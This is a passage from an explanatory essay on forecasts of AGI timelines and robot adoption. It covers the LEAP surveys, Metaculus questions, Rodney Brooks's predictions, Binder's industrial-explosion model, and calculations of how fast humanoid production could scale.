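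### LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and the public every month, as described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP. The panel should be easier to score than one-off surveys. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, it has more than 330 experts and 60 "superforecasters", people who did very well in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

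In April and May 2026, panellists forecast when AGI would exist. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI strictly, as a system on the market that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in their jobs. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Falling short in a single occupation would therefore delay the date, but the complete failure of household robots would not, because the definition covers only non-physical tasks.

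The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. The 2050 date is easy to misread, because it leaves out the 20% chance that it never happens this century. Including that, the chance by 2050 is roughly

$$0.80\times0.50=40\%$$

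and the chance reaches 50% only when the conditional forecast reaches $0.5/0.8=62.5\%$, in about 2057. (Multiplying medians from different people is only approximate.)

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal objected to how the institute had reported an earlier LEAP question on slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Panellists had estimated what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 25% for rapid progress while giving it no chance herself. The institute has corrected its wording, as a comment under its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledges, but Aigazine still presents the result as 23% odds of rapid progress.

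LEAP's panellists have tended to be too cautious on questions that have already been settled. In spring 2026 they forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. The same experts gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, but at METR's 129-day doubling time it would take about six months to get there from 3.1 hours.

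They were also surprised by mathematics. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to. The answer was 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the Riemann proof came about fourteen months later. Forecasters often score such answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. The 20% forecast scores

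$$(0.20-1)^2=0.64$$

where 0 is perfect and a coin-flip forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. One bad score proves little, since events with a 20% chance should happen a fifth of the time. But the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* also reports that both groups underestimated progress on three benchmarks, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

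People who expect human-level AI sooner have done better at forecasting benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a group of volunteers, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI. Their definition of human-level AI covers only cognitive tasks, and one year of mostly accurate benchmark forecasts is limited evidence for a date five years away. Still, their record suggests giving their views on software more weight than the 2023 survey's estimate of 2047.

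### Two questions on Metaculus

On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can submit probabilities, and the site combines them. One of its best-known questions asks when someone will announce the first general AI system. A single system has to meet four conditions:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which expert judges try to expose it, using text, images and audio
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad set of exam questions
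- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-style programming problems on the first attempt
- assemble a detailed model car, a 1:8 Ferrari kit or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions when given suitable robotic hardware

The question resolves only when all four conditions are met. Language models are already strong at exams and programming, which leaves the Turing test and the model car. If the model car kit took 200 steps and a robot succeeded at each 99% of the time, it would finish without a mistake in only 13% of attempts. It could retry some steps, but not after breaking a part. The resolution date may therefore depend on when robots can handle small plastic parts, although people often cite the question as a forecast for thinking machines.

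On a newer question, 112 forecasters in July 2026 gave a 74% chance that before 2030 a company would sell, for less than $20,000, a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video. The question resolves as "yes" only if a single robot meets all of these conditions.

Price is the easiest condition to check, and one reason Metaculus lists for a high forecast is that many robots, including humanoids, already cost less than $20,000. The terms "general-purpose" and "learn" are much vaguer. Forecasters list uncertainty about the resolution criteria as another reason to expect a "yes", presumably because a generous reading would count a robot with modest skills. Their main reason for doubt is that robots still need teleoperation to learn complex tasks.

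A cheap robot isn't necessarily useful. Skild AI's S1 learns steps from video but often fails at unfamiliar ones, and a lower price would not make it more reliable. A forecasting question would measure versatility better if it set a success rate on chores the manufacturer hadn't chosen, rather than a price.

### Rodney Brooks

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is one of the few individual forecasters who publish dated predictions about robots and score them every year. He began in 2018, sorting events into those he expected by a given date, those he expected no earlier than a given date, and those he did not expect in his lifetime. In January 2026 he said the predictions had "held up pretty well", though he had been "a little too optimistic", according to the Los Angeles Times.

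That verdict is notable because many in the industry consider him a pessimist. However, he scores his own predictions, and a prediction that something will take a long time is unlikely to be proved wrong in most years. He retired the long tables of predictions in 2026. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* explains that few dates were left and that much of the technology had gone in directions nobody expected. He still updates his views on three groups of technologies each January.

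His current forecasts run to January 2036 and appear in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. He expects robots in real use to remain far less dexterous than human hands throughout that period. He also thinks walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanism. Robots In Life's *Is This the Time He Is Wrong?* quotes him as calling company leaders' claims of imminent mass deployment "just not plausible".

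Brooks gives his reasons in an essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. People rely heavily on touch when they handle things, and a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Videos of people at work record none of what those receptors sense, so he doubts that any amount of video will teach a robot to use its fingers well. He also argues that small humanoids that fall harmlessly are a poor guide to the safety of large ones, because a robot built to the same proportions but twice as tall has eight times the mass.

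The results from 2026 partly support Brooks, since robots do worst at tasks where contact matters most. But the policy trained only to turn a cylinder in a robot hand did far better than Astra, and fingertip sensors like those on Figure's robot could supply some of the missing data. Brooks also co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in people doubting legged robots.

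Brooks's prediction about hands will be hard to score because it contains no number. His forecast for driverless cars will be easier because he names the rate of human intervention as the measure of their success. RoboDojo's precision tasks could measure dexterity, with its expert teleoperators as the standard. But the teleoperators used the same simple grippers as the robots, and Brooks's claim is about what people can do with their own hands.

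## Models of how fast versatile machines could spread

Forecasts often merge three dates: first success, when some system does a task at all; the start of practical use, when a system does it reliably at a price customers will pay; and the start of majority use, when machines do most of that work.

These dates can be far apart. In 2015 a Google car drove a blind man around Austin, Texas, with nobody else in the car. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has sold driverless rides to the public since 2020, but most taxis still have drivers. Shirt-folding robots have had their first success but are not yet practical for use in homes.

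The surveys of AI researchers told respondents to ignore adoption, so they mostly asked about practical use. Models of how machines spread are meant to estimate the time from practical use to majority use.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The fastest forecasts rely on a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce better systems that do it faster. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. From this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7.

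All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather use only AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development.

The group first extended the recent trend in AI's research judgement as a straight line, which gives July or September 2027. Extending estimates by AI developers' staff of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's main model, restricted to simulated histories that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because several of them depend on recent evidence from one company, Anthropic.

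The group's dates have also moved a lot in one year. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In July, the group's *AI 2040* described a future in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments had not intervened. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Progress was faster than the model predicted, which is a reason to take early dates seriously, but the model's errors are too large to distinguish 2027 from 2029 with much confidence.

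These are also dates for office and research work. They bear on robots only indirectly, by suggesting that robotics research might speed up too.

### Machines that build machines

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, starts where those forecasts end. Binder assumes that AI can already do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, and asks how fast physical production could then grow. Today a new factory needs people to staff it. If factories can build robots to do that work, they can put most of their output into building more factories.

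To estimate the growth rate, Binder uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A version with a single industry shows how the calculation works. Let $a$ be the share of output that production uses up as materials and energy, $b$ the value of machines and buildings needed for each dollar of yearly output, and $\delta$ the share of that equipment that wears out each year. If owners reinvest everything left over, output grows at the rate

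$$g=\frac{1-a}{b}-\delta$$

With invented values of $a=0.5$, $b=0.625$ and $\delta=0.1$, growth is 0.7 a year and output doubles in $\ln 2/0.7\approx1$ year. If each dollar of output needed twice as much equipment, growth would fall to 0.3 and doubling would take 2.3 years. The doubling time depends heavily on how much equipment each dollar of output needs, which is why Binder takes that figure from real industries.

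Binder finds a doubling time of about one year, or somewhat under two years after allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half the output, the doubling time would be 20 months. Giving up fossil fuels would bring it closer to two years. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change it, because they are a small part of the total, and mining is only about 1% of output.

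The start would be slower, because the economy has few autonomous robots and few spare machine tools to make them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. So even in the fast case, several years pass between practical and majority use.

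Some forecasts go much further. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a sequence from AI directing human workers, to machines that copy themselves, to manufacturing at the scale of atoms. They also discuss the case for doubling every week. That pace could not last long, because a fleet of 50,000 robots weighing 60 kg each would, after a year of weekly doubling, weigh nearly a fifth as much as the Moon. Davidson and MacAskill accept that natural resources set limits.

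The weakest step in Binder's argument is probably the claim that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Current language models are too slow to control walking directly and fail at most work that requires precision. A much better model might overcome both problems, but being able to do every remote job doesn't guarantee that it would.

### People and organizations as the limit

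In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

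Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, use lags invention by decades. Robots that work near people or handle hot pans are in such fields.

Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He considers a few more years negligible, since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled employees than like cars or trains, because an employer can just give them a job. Regulation would also slow adoption, but a country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them.

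This is a reasonable answer to whether the explosion will happen, but it is less helpful for predicting when. A lag of 15 years makes a significant difference to a forecast for 2040. The comparison with skilled employees also holds only if the machines need little supervision, which is not yet true for most long office jobs or for housework.

Kapoor and colleagues answer the feedback-loop argument by questioning how forecasters measure the loop. Most tests of AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, and AI agents do much worse on open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues accept that delays could change, and they want to know whether trials could be made faster, for example by testing drugs in computer simulations. This makes their position more sensible, but it is harder to test because the essay gives no date by which slow adoption should have proved them right.

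### Tasks that stay hard to automate

Economists have another reason to expect slower growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that tasks that are essential but hard to improve can hold back a whole economy, however productive the rest becomes. For example, robot bricklayers can't finish more houses than electricians can wire.

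If a share $h$ of all work still needs people, and everyone whose job disappears moves into that work, output can grow by a factor of at most $1/h$ before labour runs short again. Binder argues that this limit is a small problem, because output could still grow 20-fold with one task in 20 left to people. That would take 4.3 years at one doubling a year, and he thinks someone will probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

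The result depends mainly on whether the freed workers can do the remaining tasks. If only a fifth of all workers could, the limit in the same example would be fourfold, which would take two years to reach.

Distance makes it even harder to move workers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says that robots may do 99% of many jobs while a person has to be present for the rest. A mine in Chile, for example, would still need someone on site. Lee also doubts that AI would have all the unwritten knowledge that keeps a chip factory running, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

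Ajeya Cotra, of METR, replies that chip production is valuable enough for companies to train AI on that knowledge. A sufficiently general AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She thinks it more likely than not that within ten years machines will be able to maintain and expand themselves without any human labour. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. Doing without human labour entirely is a much stricter condition than majority use, since a single essential job that machines can't do would prevent it.

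Lee expects ordinary spread to take 10 to 20 years, from a working prototype with human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. He bases this partly on Starship's delivery robots, which are simple boxes on wheels that carry lunches. They worked well when he visited six years ago, and the company has grown a lot since, but they still aren't everywhere.

### How long would 100 million robots take?

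A simple production model can test Lee's estimate. If manufacturers ship $S$ robots in the first year and shipments grow by a fraction $g$ each year, the number of years needed to build $N$ robots is

$$n=\frac{\ln(1+gN/S)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter (DIGITIMES, *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊*, 2026). If fourth-quarter shipments match the third quarter's, the total for the year will be about 54,000.

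With $S=54{,}000$ and $N=100$ million, $n$ is 16.9 years at 50% growth and 10.9 years at 100%. The table counts 2026 as the first year and ignores retirements. Its last column covers a billion robots, because billions of people do physical work and 100 million machines would replace only a small part of it. For that column, production stops growing once it reaches 100 million a year, slightly more than current world output of motor vehicles.

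| Yearly growth | Stock passes 100 million | Robots built that year | Stock passes 1 billion, with production capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2053 | 22 million | 2065 |
| 40% | 2045 | 32 million | 2055 |
| 50% | 2042 | 35 million | 2052 |
| 100% | 2036 | 55 million | 2045 |

Disagreements about the starting figure have little effect on the dates. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports that a little over 22,000 humanoids were shipped in the first half of 2026. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites a figure of nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. This difference moves the dates by about four months at 50% growth and about seven months at 25%.

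Counting only full-size humanoids makes more difference. If they keep their 2025 share of a bit under half, this adds about two years to the time needed to reach 100 million at 50% growth and just over one year at 100%. Retirements matter less. If every robot lasted only three years, the number in use would reach 100 million about ten months later at 50% growth and about two months later at 100%.

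The future growth rate matters most, and recent growth is a poor guide to it. IDC's figure for the first half of the year was 432% higher than a year earlier. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that humanoid production doubled every six months up to 2025, when it reached about 16,000. If that trend continued, production would reach about 75 million in 2031. They distrust this result because the growth started from very few robots and most buyers want them for research or marketing. DIGITIMES attributes much of the latest growth to shops, theme parks and public venues. These purchases don't show how many people would buy a humanoid to do varied work.

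By contrast, industrial robot installations in 2025 were about 11 times the 2026 humanoid figure but grew by only 11%, according to IFR. If installations kept growing at that rate each year, it would take 29 years to install 100 million.

### What cars, phones and electric cars achieved

Other products show what growth rates manufacturers can sustain. The figures for American cars come from the US Census Bureau's historical statistics, those for smartphones from the research firm Gartner, and those for electric cars from the International Energy Agency.

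| Product | Period | Sales in the first year | Sales in the last year | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars made in the US | 1905–1915 | 24,250 | 895,930 | 43% |
| Smartphones, worldwide | 2007–2013 | 122 million | 968 million | 41% |
| Electric cars, worldwide | 2012–2024 | About 130,000 | More than 17 million | About 50% |

All three grew at 40% to 50% a year for at least six years, and none came close to doubling every year for that long. The American car industry is perhaps the best comparison, because it started from a similar number of machines and sold a new kind of product. Its growth then slowed to about 15% a year between 1915 and 1925. If humanoids followed the same path from 2026 and growth stayed at the slower rate, their stock would reach 100 million in about 2050.

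Wars have produced faster growth. Denain and Rivière calculate that American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Production of synthetic rubber grew 4.65-fold a year, though building the industry from almost nothing took four years. Wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, but no government has yet done anything similar for robots.

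Denain and Rivière also consider a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual work and demand surges at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year three years later. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. From their starting point of 200,000 a year, production would have to roughly double every year to reach the lowest range, and triple or more to reach the middle one.

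Annual doubling therefore seems physically possible if demand is enormous. But demand for versatile robots looks unlikely to get that high by the end of 2027, because the best systems still fail about half of RoboDojo's simulated tasks.

### Parts, prices and demand

Most robot parts are plentiful. The main exception is the precision reducer, a gearbox that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Factories make about 3 million of the planetary type a year, and a simple humanoid needs six. Even if all of them went to humanoids, that would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year, a number the 100% path passes in 2030. Building 55 million humanoids in 2036 would take about 110 times today's output of these reducers.

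Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think suppliers could raise it 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. But more dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, so the robots best suited to varied work may also be the hardest to mass-produce.

Factories are less of an obstacle. Building one takes 6 to 9 months in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) suggests that most humanoids are already made in China, where factories can be built fastest. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

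Prices will probably fall as production grows. Going from 100,000 robots to 100 million takes about ten doublings. If each doubling cut the cost by 15%, a moderate rate chosen only as an example, robots would end up about 80% cheaper.

Whether people buy robots depends more on how much work the robots do. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works day and night, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, pays for itself in six weeks. If it works 40 hours a week at half a person's speed, it saves $600 a week and pays for itself in 50 weeks. If repairs and human help then cost $400 a week, it takes almost three years, by which time the robot may have worn out. Lee makes a similar point about a robot that has to go back to the factory whenever a motor in its elbow fails.

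He also thinks simpler machines, such as fixed arms, will take much of the market. That would mean fewer humanoids but not necessarily less work done by robots, so a low humanoid count in 2040 would be only weak evidence that versatile machines had failed to spread.

### Copying software and building robots

Once an AI model can do an office task well, its developer can offer it to every customer the same day, if there is enough computing power to run it. The wait between practical and majority use of AI in office work therefore depends mostly on how quickly customers can reorganize their work, check the results and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is strongest for office work because manufacturing adds so little delay.

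Widespread use of robots requires both the organizational change and enough machines. Suppose someone releases a robot policy as capable as a human manual worker at the start of 2031. Even if shipments have doubled every year since 2026, there will be only about 1.7 million humanoids to run it. Working day and night, they could replace about 7 million people who each work 40 hours a week.

Cotra points out that better software could make existing robots much more useful. The five million industrial robots now in factories are obvious candidates, although many would need cameras, new grippers and safety checks. Better software would probably help less with the 33 million wheeled robots built in 2025, because most are robot vacuum cleaners without arms.

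AI could also direct people to do physical work. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society through workers who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots can affordably do everything people can, though he doubts the workers would accept it. In a milder version, AI would tell a novice how to do a job such as fixing a boiler. Because this needs no new robots, it could spread AI's knowledge through physical work nearly as fast as software spreads.
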